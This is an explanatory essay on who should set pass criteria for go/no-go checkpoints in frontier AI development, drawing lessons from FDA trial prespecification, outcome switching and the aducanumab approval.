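# Who should set the pass criteria for go/no-go checkpoints on AI development

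## What a go/no-go checkpoint is and what its pass criteria consist of

A go/no-go checkpoint is a point in a product's development at which work may continue only if the product meets a stated standard. Engineers also call it a stage gate or a milestone. Drug regulators require one before a medicine goes on sale, and defense departments require several before a weapon goes into production. Since late 2023, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models have written checkpoints into their published safety frameworks. A checkpoint's pass criteria are everything that determines what counts as passing. Whoever writes them decides much of the outcome before anyone runs a test, so it matters whether the writer is the developer, a public authority or another body.

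### Where checkpoints can sit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that much of the risk from advanced AI could come from a small number of company decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. A checkpoint can be placed at either of these decisions, and at two points between them.

A checkpoint before training has no model to test, so it has to rely on the planned computing power and on forecasts from earlier models. During the run, staff can pause training and test the unfinished model. Once training ends, the company decides whether its own employees and automated systems may use the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision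 than about how they make public releases. The last checkpoint is at release, when testers can examine the finished model together with its safeguards.

Experts lean toward later checkpoints. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Evaluation before deployment averaged 1.46, evaluation during training 0.83, and evaluation before training 0.46. However, a check at release comes too late for some harms, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and employees can misuse one.

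A checkpoint without a written criterion, wherever it sits, can still lead to a decision, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the model passed. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to judge its risk acceptable, and that a limit fixed in advance makes this harder to do.

Most companies have a procedure for go/no-go decisions but no clear limit on the risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve company frameworks. Ten scored 50% or more for having such a procedure, but none reached 25% for stating how much risk the company would tolerate. The frameworks often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. These grades are for published documents, and internal practice may be better or worse. According to *Bounding the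 Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms either.

### One criterion, taken apart

In this hypothetical example, with invented numbers, a developer wants to release a model with strong computer-security skills. Its board worries about a cyberattack that cuts off a city's water for more than a day.

Suppose criminals make 200 serious attempts of this kind a year and one in a thousand succeeds. That gives a baseline of 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. The board decides that the model may add at most 0.1 a year, or one per decade. This limit is the tolerated risk, and here it is a marginal risk, meaning risk the model adds to the baseline. The baseline is a factual estimate, but the limit is a value judgement. The board set it by weighing people who might lose their water against people who would gain from the model, and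 a parliament could choose a limit ten times lower without getting any fact wrong.

Nobody can measure attacks per year directly from a model, so the developer needs a capability that stands in for the risk. Its analysts split an attack into three steps. Ten percent of attempts get into the utility's office network, 5% of those cross to the computers that run the pumps, and 20% of those do lasting damage. This gives the one in a thousand above (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20). Attackers are most likely to fail at the crossing, so the analysts choose skill at that step as the capability to watch. With 200 attempts a year, the limit allows successes to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, or from 0.1% to 0.15% of attempts. The success rate reaches 0.15% when the crossing rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. Under the parliament's stricter tolerance, the crossing rate could rise only to 5.25%, so almost any useful help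 to an attacker would break the limit.

This part is technical, and experts can get it wrong. If the model also tempts more people to try, 300 attempts a year at the old success rate use up the entire tolerance without anyone becoming more skilled. (Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build their estimates of expected harm from the same ingredients: attempts, chance of success and harm per success.)

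The developer then builds a simulated utility network and has the model attempt the crossing 100 times. The analysts judge that a model that succeeds in 20% of runs would raise real criminals to the 7.5% crossing rate. This is probably the least reliable number in the chain, because it relies on laboratory performance to predict real-world crime. The analysts halve the 20% and set the cut-off at 10% to allow for whatever the test misses. Technical analysis can estimate the uncertainty but cannot settle how much caution it deserves. Ziosi and colleagues observe that company frameworks often omit such a safety margin.

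Now suppose the model succeeds in 8 runs out of 100. That is below the 10% threshold, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval for the true rate stretches from about 4% to about 15%. The model therefore fails if the developer must show that the rate is below 10%, but passes if somebody else must show that it is above 10%. Assigning this burden of proof is a judgement about which mistake would be worse. It also determines who pays for more testing. The developer would need about 900 runs at the same success rate to bring the whole interval under 10%.

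Finally, a person or body has to decide whether to proceed. They can apply the criterion as written or grant a waiver, which is an explicit decision to go ahead even though the model has not met the criterion. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company's executives typically make the final decision.

By this stage the criterion is "no more than 10% of runs on the simulated network", which looks like pure engineering but still depends on the board's choice of one extra attack per decade. Experts convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD at the AI Action Summit made the same point. The summary of their discussion, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes thresholds as laden with value judgements and warns that expressing them as probabilities can hide this.

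### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is the level at which a model meets or breaches a criterion. Writers on AI policy distinguish three types of threshold by what each measures.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Anyone can forecast and check this number early, but it is a weak indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, like the 10% on the simulated network. A risk threshold is the maximum allowed level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, like the 0.1 extra attacks a year.

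The invented developer followed the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend. It set a risk threshold, modeled the path from the model's abilities to the harm, and derived the capability threshold from that. In 2024, they complained that companies skipped the first step. Developers asked whether a capability could possibly lead to a catastrophe and mostly left out how likely that was. Capability thresholds chosen this way may be far stricter for one danger than for another without anyone noticing, because skill at biology and skill at hacking have no common unit, whereas the risks from both can be measured in deaths or dollars per year.

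Koessler and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate these risks well, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst cases are rare by nature. They therefore propose that, for now, risk thresholds should inform where capability thresholds are set without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide. They also concede that a hard limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they offer is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack. In the water example, the analyst who estimates the crossing rate would then not know which estimate would get the model released.

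They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set risk thresholds. Setting a threshold requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much expense a given reduction in risk is worth, and deciding how cautious to be when the estimates are poor, and the harm would fall largely on people who have no say in the company. This argument supports letting regulators set the threshold of 0.1 attacks a year, but it gives them no special claim to design the simulated network. The same authors note that knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable.

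The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has conceded much of this. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves the final balance of risk and benefit to "inclusive public discourse", outside input and "appropriate governance structures". The Forum's members at the time included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the concession goes against their own interests, but it doesn't commit any of them to handing over the decision.

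### What other industries tolerate

Regulators in other fields have set numerical limits on tolerable risk for decades. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee et al.), a March 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected tolerances for accidents that kill many people at once and proposed them as a guide for AI. The table shows the range of those tolerances beside limits on the risk to any one person, which Koessler and colleagues gathered the same year.

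| Where | Event | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below | Collected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing, per flight-hour | 1 in 1 billion | – | Koessler and colleagues |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public, per plant-year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Koessler and colleagues |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Koessler and colleagues |
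| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths, per year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | Koessler and colleagues |
| Range across several countries and industries | 1,000 or more deaths, per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion | Generally 100 times lower | Anderson-Samways and colleagues |

For an accident that kills a thousand people, the Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter than the British one, so anyone copying a limit from another industry still has to choose which industry. Even so, comparing a criterion with these limits can show that it is very loose. In early 2024, Anthropic tentatively planned to trigger its strictest safeguards when the risk of misuse with AI roughly equaled the risk without it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited research that put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 a year, which is a hundred times the loosest limit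 in their range. They recommended absolute limits instead, partly because a company can pick whichever estimate of the existing risk suits it.

People disagree about how far the comparison holds. Participants in the UK–OECD workshop objected that AI changes constantly, has a short accident record and serves no single purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The reply seems right about the tolerance, which a society can state before it has any accident data. It is less convincing on whether anyone could show that a model stays within that tolerance.

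### Three kinds of setter

Developers can set their own pass criteria. Their staff know the model best, and they can rewrite a test within weeks when a new ability makes the old one useless. But the company profits from a pass and faces pressure from rivals. Anterola and colleagues describe company thresholds as ad hoc, thinly justified and often dependent on private tests, so that when one firm sets a weak criterion, others face pressure to match it.

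A regulator is a public authority, so it can answer to the people at risk and hold every developer to the same criteria. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But a regulator usually knows less about the technology than developers do, moves more slowly, and may give in to political or industry pressure.

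Third-party-set criteria come from a body that is neither the developer nor the government, such as a standards organization or an independent laboratory. Such a body can have technical skill without a stake in selling the model, and it can hold competing models to one standard. But it can't stop a release unless a law or contract gives it that power, and it may depend on developers for access or money. The skills are also scarce. Ziosi and colleagues note that only a handful of well-resourced organizations can evaluate frontier models rigorously from outside.

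The 2024 survey asked experts who should set the thresholds. "Solely by AI companies" averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all 98 statements, and "solely by governments" averaged −0.42. Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. These answers seem to reflect a worry about conflicts of interest, since the statement that such conflicts can influence the setting of thresholds scored 1.54, the second-highest in the survey.

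Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive, and there are reasons to be cautious about them. Most of the people invited belonged to the OECD's network of policy experts, and only about a fifth of respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector. It is also easy to favor a panel that includes everybody when nobody has to say how it would vote. More important here, the question treated "thresholds" as one thing. For respondents who wanted governments to choose the tolerated risk and companies to design the tests, only one statement came close. It had governments set outer limits and companies set individual thresholds, and its average score was −0.03.

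### Honest revision and drift

Pass criteria have to change, because models become too capable for existing tests and researchers find mistakes. Drift is a change to a criterion, its test or how it is interpreted, made once the results are known or foreseeable, whatever the motive. The usual defense against drift is prespecification, which means fixing the criteria in writing before the results are known.

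Suppose the hypothetical model had succeeded in 12 runs, above the cut-off of 10. Engineers then discover that 5 of those successes depended on a flaw in the simulated network that no real utility has. They exclude those 5, which leaves 7, and pass the model.

The flaw may be real, but the timing is a bad sign, because nobody would have looked for one if the original score had been 7. The direction is also a bad sign, since the correction makes passing easier. It matters who approved the change, because a safety officer with nothing to gain from the release is a better judge than the product team. It also matters whether the change applies to the model already tested. The developer could record the failure, repair the network, have an outsider approve the repair in writing and run all 100 attempts again. A fresh run is fairer than a recount, because without the flaw the model might have found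 another way across. None of these signs is conclusive alone. Drift can also make criteria stricter, as when a regulator tightens them after seeing a result it dislikes.

If a developer is convinced that its model is safe despite the 12 successes, it is more honest to use the waiver than to change the cut-off. Critics can then challenge the decision, and the cut-off stays at 10 for the next model.

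Outsiders rarely see enough to apply these tests. Two frameworks changed while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 pace; the next version dropped the figure and the dates. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Both changes loosen a commitment, but whether either counts as drift depends on what the companies knew about their coming models. Neither company gave a clear justification that would help an outsider judge.

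A criterion that measures marginal risk against a moving baseline can also loosen without any change in its wording. Suppose five developers each add 0.1 water attacks a year, and each counts its rivals' released models as part of the baseline. All five pass, although attacks rise from 0.2 a year to 0.7. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep", but it also warns that a baseline fixed at, for example, 2023 could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It does not choose between a moving and a fixed baseline.

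## Drug trials: criteria agreed with the regulator before the results

Drug companies and their regulators have practiced prespecification for decades. In the United States, the company that wants to sell a medicine (the "sponsor") designs and pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results justify approval. Before the most important trials begin, the sponsor and the FDA can agree in writing on what the trials will measure and how statisticians will analyze the results.

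### From the first dose to approval

New drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses they tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to look for early signs of benefit and settle on a dose. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, which usually provides the main evidence for approval. Each phase ends in a checkpoint. After phases 1 and 2, the sponsor mostly decides whether to keep funding the drug, although the FDA can halt trials it considers unsafe. After phase 3, the FDA decides whether the drug can be sold.

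The sponsor drafts the phase 3 protocol. It states who may enroll, what dose they get, what the drug is compared with, and the primary outcome, which determines whether the trial succeeds. The sponsor and the FDA discuss the plan at an end-of-phase-2 meeting. The sponsor can then request a special protocol assessment, in which FDA staff judge whether a trial run this way could support approval. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the agency's guide to the process, staff aim to answer within 45 days and refuse requests for clinical trials that have already started. Without agreement, the sponsor can revise the protocol or run the trial anyway.

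An agreement settles the main design choices, including the outcomes and the planned analysis, but it doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA makes much of the value judgement, including how much harm to accept in return for how much benefit, after it has seen the results.

Once a trial has begun, US law allows only two ways to change the agreement. Both sides can consent in writing, or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can identify a new "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. The FDA's examples include data that undermine the agreed outcome, a safety problem in related drugs, and false information from the sponsor. The agency must explain its reasons and offer a meeting, and the sponsor can appeal to more senior officials. From 1997 through 2016, the FDA's main drug center made more than 1,000 agreements and rescinded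 fewer than 1% of them.

Sponsors still worry about the exception. The biotechnology industry's association, BIO (2016), asked the FDA to explain more fully what counts as a "substantial scientific issue", but the final guide still leaves this to case-by-case judgement. The FDA also had doubts about how binding the process should sound. Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (2009) reported that the program's next renewal might play down the word "agreement".

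The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, later reported that the FDA had rescinded its agreement on ANCHOR, a trial in which the company Amarin tested whether its fish-oil drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The drug had lowered them, but the FDA no longer accepted triglycerides as a stand-in for heart risk, because other drugs that lowered them had failed to prevent heart attacks. The FDA had made its criterion stricter after Amarin met the old one, though it had a scientific reason and had to defend it openly.

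A statistical analysis plan fills in the details that a protocol leaves open. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 60 improve and 20 drop out. The success rate is 60% if the dropouts count as failures and 75% if the statisticians leave them out. Both choices are defensible, so the sponsor's statisticians should choose before they learn which patients received the drug.

The sponsor also enters the trial in a public registry. Congress created the main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, through a 1997 law. Each entry lists the trial's primary and secondary outcomes, so outsiders can later compare them with the published outcomes.

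Doctors paid by the sponsor then measure the outcomes. In a blinded trial, neither they nor their patients know who is taking the drug, so a doctor who hopes it works cannot easily bias the results. Blinding therefore removes much of the need for an independent evaluator.

Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product. Its members see the results while everyone else remains blinded, and they can recommend stopping the trial under rules written before it began. The sponsor formally makes the decision, but would find it hard to justify continuing if the board warned of harm.

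Finally, the FDA reviews the whole application. It can reject a drug whose trial met its primary outcome, or approve one on a criterion the trials were not designed around, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test it on five independent outcomes. For each one they accept a 5% chance that luck alone will look like success. The chance that all five correctly show no effect is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one false success is about 23%.

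A sponsor that named one outcome before seeing the results would wrongly report success for one in 20 useless drugs. If it could choose the best of five outcomes afterwards, it would wrongly report success for nearly one in four, without falsifying any measurements.

In practice, the chance of at least one false positive is usually lower because outcomes overlap. For example, patients who have heart attacks are also more likely to die. But many trials measure far more than five outcomes, and with twelve independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance rises to 46%. A sponsor can still test several outcomes honestly if it sets a stricter threshold for each. If it tests five independent outcomes at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%.

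Checking the data early creates a similar problem. If a monitoring board checked five times at equal intervals and stopped at the first result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, a useless drug would appear to have an effect about 14% of the time. Boards therefore require much stronger evidence at the start. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule, the first of five checks requires a result that chance would produce about five times in a million, and the threshold rises to about 4% by the last check.

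These rules can end a trial for harm as well as for success. In 2002 the monitoring board for the Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormone therapy recommended stopping it because breast cancers had crossed a limit that the designers had set in advance.

This arithmetic also applies outside medicine. An AI developer that can choose among five versions of a safety test after seeing the scores has the same advantage as the drug sponsor choosing among five outcomes.

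### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines what happened when researchers had to declare their outcomes. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All the later trials had entered their outcomes in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

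The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier reports did not identify a primary outcome.

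Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. The sample is small, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less room to improve results, and the institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo.

In their list of trials, 12 of the 25 later ones received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so registration could not have constrained the original design of those 12. At most it limited what the researchers could report at the end. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a stand-in such as blood pressure or artery width as the primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change doesn't explain the fall in the success rate, because among trials that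 measured illness or death directly, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later analysis, found that 33 of 120 such trials significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. Choosing outcomes after the results were known probably inflated some of the earlier successes, but these 55 trials can't show how many.

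### Switched outcomes and the journals' replies

Registration helps only if somebody compares the entry with the published report. In late 2015 a team at Oxford did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. The team checked each report against the protocol written before the trial began, or against the registry entry if they couldn't find such a protocol. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the report disclosed the change.

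Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undisclosed discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

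Editors gave several reasons. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the published reports included outcomes that had not been planned. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the team one to seven hours per trial. *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. Its editors wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They had checked the disputed articles and found nothing that should change how readers interpret the trials.

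The *Annals* editors have a point, because many of the discrepancies involved secondary outcomes, and Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the changes altered any trial's conclusion or why researchers had made them. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favored significant results in about half the trials where researchers had checked. But the objection that plans can be wrong supports disclosing changes, which the reporting standard already allowed. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after writing the protocol, and said so in the paper.

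The journals had publicly supported the rules but had little to lose by ignoring them. The FDA is in a stronger position, because it can see the original protocol and refuse approval.

### A regulator that depends on industry fees

That power is useful only if the FDA is willing to disappoint sponsors, whose fees have helped pay for its reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In return, the FDA commits to performance goals, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years. These goals include the 45-day target for special protocol assessments, so the fee program also affects how quickly the FDA considers a proposed criterion.

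Supporters say the fees made reviews faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) contrasts an average review time of more than 29 months in 1992 with a median approval time today of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, also points out that the law forbids using fees to replace public funding. Shorter reviews aren't by themselves evidence of lower standards, since the agency could simply have hired more reviewers.

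Some evidence suggests that standards fell as industry funding rose. A *JAMA* study by Darrow and colleagues, reported by Michigan Public (2020), examined approvals, legal changes and industry funding from 1983 through 2018. Almost half of recent approvals rested on a single main trial, where two or more had been usual, and the FDA relied more often on surrogate measures such as tumor shrinkage. But Congress also passed laws over this period that encouraged faster approval, and their effect can't be separated from that of industry funding by looking at the trend alone.

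Reviewers who hope to work for drug companies have a related conflict, because they have a reason not to antagonize a future employer. Taking such a job later doesn't show that any earlier decision was biased. *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, describes 2026 research that found outside influence on FDA decisions hard to measure. Concern about fees and job moves therefore rests more on the incentives than on proof that they have changed particular approvals.

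Removing the industry's money without replacing it would weaken the agency in another way. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the FDA was still short of staff after the mass departures of 2025. An agency with too few experts has to rely more on the sponsor's account of its own drug.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently loosened its evidence standards, mostly by changing what it expects before trials begin. In November 2025 it introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway. Critics quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* found the pathway unclear. The draft guidance that followed in February 2026 covers therapies tailored to individual patients, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

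Prasad and Makary (2026) announced a broader change the same month in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The agency would normally require one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, which could include animal studies, data on related drugs or an understanding of how the drug works. The law had allowed this since 1997. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for biological products.

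A second trial makes it much less likely that a useless drug will pass by luck. Such a drug would meet the FDA's usual threshold by chance in 1 of 40 trials (2.5%), but would meet it in two independent trials only 1 time in 1,600. Under the new default, confirmatory evidence has to make up for the missing second trial, but nobody can express the strength of an animal study, for example, as a comparable probability.

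Prasad and Makary replied that the number of trials is a poor measure of quality. In passages quoted by European Pharmaceutical Review, they argued that even two trials can give false assurance, for example if the control group is substandard or if researchers write the statistical plan afterwards. This is a fair criticism of two bad trials, but it doesn't show that one good trial is as convincing as two good ones.

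The FDA put the policy into revised draft guidance in June. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a sponsor with one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or "strong" confirmatory evidence. The agency also dropped its 2019 statement that two trials are more convincing than one. Sponsors must still plan the main analysis in advance, and the FDA may accept a looser cut-off than 2.5% only if the sponsor justifies it and both sides agree beforehand.

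In practice, the FDA had been approving drugs on one trial for years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 approvals had most often been based on one study. The average in 2024 was 1.39 studies per approval, according to *Many Drugs Approved by FDA Based on Results of a Single Study* (Healthcare Purchasing News).

Unlike drift, the June guidance was a public change to the standard for drugs in general, and the FDA invited comments on the draft, so it was not rescuing a particular product that had failed. But *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports concerns from former officials about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Both officials behind the policy had left their posts by late July, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner,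 2026) reported on December 1 that the agency again had a temporary head. Regulator-set criteria can therefore change with the regulator's leadership, even when no single sponsor can change them.

### Why a drug is easier to judge than an AI model

A drug stays the same during its trial. Once the trial has started, the FDA may treat even a change to a diagnostic test developed alongside the drug as grounds to rescind its agreement. AI developers, by contrast, routinely retrain models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools, so a score from March may no longer apply in June.

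The sponsor also has to specify the drug's intended use. Approval covers a particular disease, group of patients and dose, so regulators can rely heavily on a single primary outcome. Doctors can prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the trial still tests it for a defined one. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of uses, and no developer would seek approval for the uses that worry people most.

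Drug trials also have a control group. When researchers randomly give half the patients a placebo, they can estimate the drug's effect by comparing the two halves. A developer can do this for a small part of the problem, by giving half of a group of volunteers access to the model and comparing how well the two halves complete a laboratory task, but it cannot do the same for the harm itself. In the earlier water-utility example, the board's limit allowed successful attacks to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take well over a century of attack records, even if the old rate were known exactly and nothing else changed. A heart-drug trial can finish in a few years because thousands of patients are at risk at the same time.

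## Aducanumab: a drug approved on a different criterion after its trials

The biotechnology company Biogen agreed with the FDA in advance on how to test its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but in 2021 the FDA approved the drug on a different measure. Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Many researchers think amyloid drives the disease, but the biostatistician Scott Emerson counted 26 earlier compounds aimed at amyloid that had failed (*A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, 2022). Emerson sat on the panel that advised the FDA about aducanumab and opposed approval.

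### Two identical trials with different results

In 2014 and 2015 Biogen prepared two phase 3 trials under a special protocol assessment, the FDA's advance agreement on a trial's design. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which included 3,285 patients. Each trial divided its patients equally among a high dose, a low dose and a placebo. The primary outcome was the change after 78 weeks on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse, on which trained raters score thinking and everyday functioning. Biogen expected placebo patients to worsen by 2 points and made the trials large enough to detect a difference of half a point.

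Once about half the patients had been enrolled long enough to complete 78 weeks, outside statisticians estimated each trial's chance of ending with a significant benefit. Both trials were to stop for "futility" if this chance was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The statisticians predicted how the remaining patients would fare by pooling the two trials, assuming that trials with the same design would have similar results. But high-dose patients had declined 18% less than placebo patients in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The independent monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on March 21, 2019. A later calculation that kept the trials separate put the high dose's chance of success at 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, so the futility rule would not have stopped either trial.

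Biogen wrote the futility rule in advance but did not revise it when the trials changed. In March 2017 the company raised the high dose for carriers of a gene variant, who made up about two-thirds of the patients. If the drug worked, patients who finished early were a poor guide to those who would finish later. Emerson would have discarded the futility analysis when the dose changed.

Doctors kept collecting data while the statisticians worked, so Biogen could later analyze a much larger set. Biogen followed the original plan, except that it excluded data recorded after the announcement.

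| High dose compared with placebo, week 78 | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decline (primary outcome) | 0.39 points less (22%) | 0.03 points more (2%) |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |
| Amyloid signal on brain scans | 0.278 lower | 0.232 lower |

The p-value is the chance that a useless drug would produce a difference at least this large in either direction. It is 1.2% for EMERGE alone, but the chance that at least one of two trials would produce a result this extreme is about 2.4%. Emerson made the same correction and added that the FDA had historically wanted a p-value below 1% when it relied on a single trial.

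### A year of joint analysis

At a conference in May 2019, Biogen's head of research told Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, about the new findings, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting in June, the two sides agreed that it would have been better not to declare futility. FDA staff proposed a "bilateral effort involving the Agency and sponsor", as quoted in Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020), a complaint from a consumer group.

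*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022), a congressional staff report, identifies at least 115 of these contacts between July 2019 and July 2020, counting meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The true number is unknown because the FDA had no clear record of its informal contacts.

Much of the joint work went into explaining why ENGAGE had failed. Biogen's main explanation was that ENGAGE had recruited patients faster, so fewer of them received the increased dose in time. Those who had the opportunity to take the full dose throughout did about as well as similar patients in EMERGE. A second explanation was that, by chance, nine patients in ENGAGE's high-dose group declined unusually fast, compared with four or five in each of the other groups. Excluding all such patients changed the high-dose result from 2%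 worse than placebo to 6% better.

Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, accepted neither explanation. He pointed out that the low dose had done slightly better than the high dose in ENGAGE. He also noted that patients without the gene variant seemed to benefit less than carriers, even though their target had been the full dose from the start. More broadly, he objected that explanations found after the results were known cannot outweigh a planned analysis.

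Massie also doubted EMERGE, partly because side effects could have let some patients guess what they were taking. Scans showed brain swelling in about 35% of high-dose patients and 3% of placebo patients, and doctors often had to pause treatment. Kevin Krudys, the FDA's clinical reviewer, replied that the benefit remained when he excluded scores recorded after such side effects. He called EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" because three secondary outcomes also favored the drug, and he recommended ordinary approval. FDA staff therefore disagreed before any outsider gave an opinion.

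### The vote and the new criterion

The FDA can ask an advisory committee, mostly scientists from outside government, for an opinion on a drug. It convened one for aducanumab on November 6, 2020. FDA staff and Biogen wrote the main briefing document together, a format the agency had used only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. The House committees' staff found that the FDA had asked Biogen to move a paragraph drafted by the agency into the company's section. The advisory committee's members also received Massie's review and a recorded talk by him, but he had no slot to present at the meeting, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*.

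The last question was whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Nobody voted yes, ten members voted no and one was uncertain. Five voted yes when asked whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease, and six were uncertain. The FDA did not ask them whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients.

FDA officials kept considering ordinary approval until April 7, 2021, when an internal council responded unfavorably to the idea. On April 28 they told Biogen that they would consider accelerated approval instead, and on June 7 they granted it.

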